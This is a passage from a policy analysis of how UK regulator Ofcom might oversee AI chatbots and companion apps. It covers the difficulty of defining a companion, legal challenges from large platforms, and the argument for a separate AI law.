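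It may also be impossible to define a companion well. McStay proposes regulating emulated empathy wherever it appears, whether in Replika or ChatGPT. This avoids sorting products into types, but almost every modern chatbot sounds warm, so a regulator would still have to decide how much warmth is too much. Rules on particular behaviour would be easier to write. Neither "don't claim to be human when a user sincerely asks" nor "don't discourage a user from leaving" needs a definition of a companion, though such rules would miss subtler problems like Maya's.

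Any definition also has to hold up in court. Cheshire described Ofcom's head of legal as one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X that week. A company with a large legal team would have good reason to contest a vague phrase such as "intimate functionality", while a small companion company might comply or leave the UK instead.

The Foundation for Information Policy Research also doubts that Ofcom should regulate AI at all. It fears that Ofcom will become the default regulator for technologies far outside communications. It wants Ofcom to resist taking on AI and to explore alternatives with policymakers, such as a separate AI law. It argues that software tools need different rules from content that people post online. The government responds that the existing system can include tailored duties for chatbots, and that companies benefit from a consistent approach. Cheshire thinks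 Ofcom is about the right size but needs more resources for online safety, particularly to enforce the social media ban.

The government has the better argument on illegal images, because an illegal image is just as harmful when standalone Grok makes it as when it appears on X, and Ofcom already knows the field. The foundation's objection is stronger for companions, whose most worrying behaviour is hard to address under an Act designed to regulate individual pieces of content. A separate law could be based on how companions behave towards users, but it would have to wait for parliamentary time, and ministers took their new power to avoid that delay.
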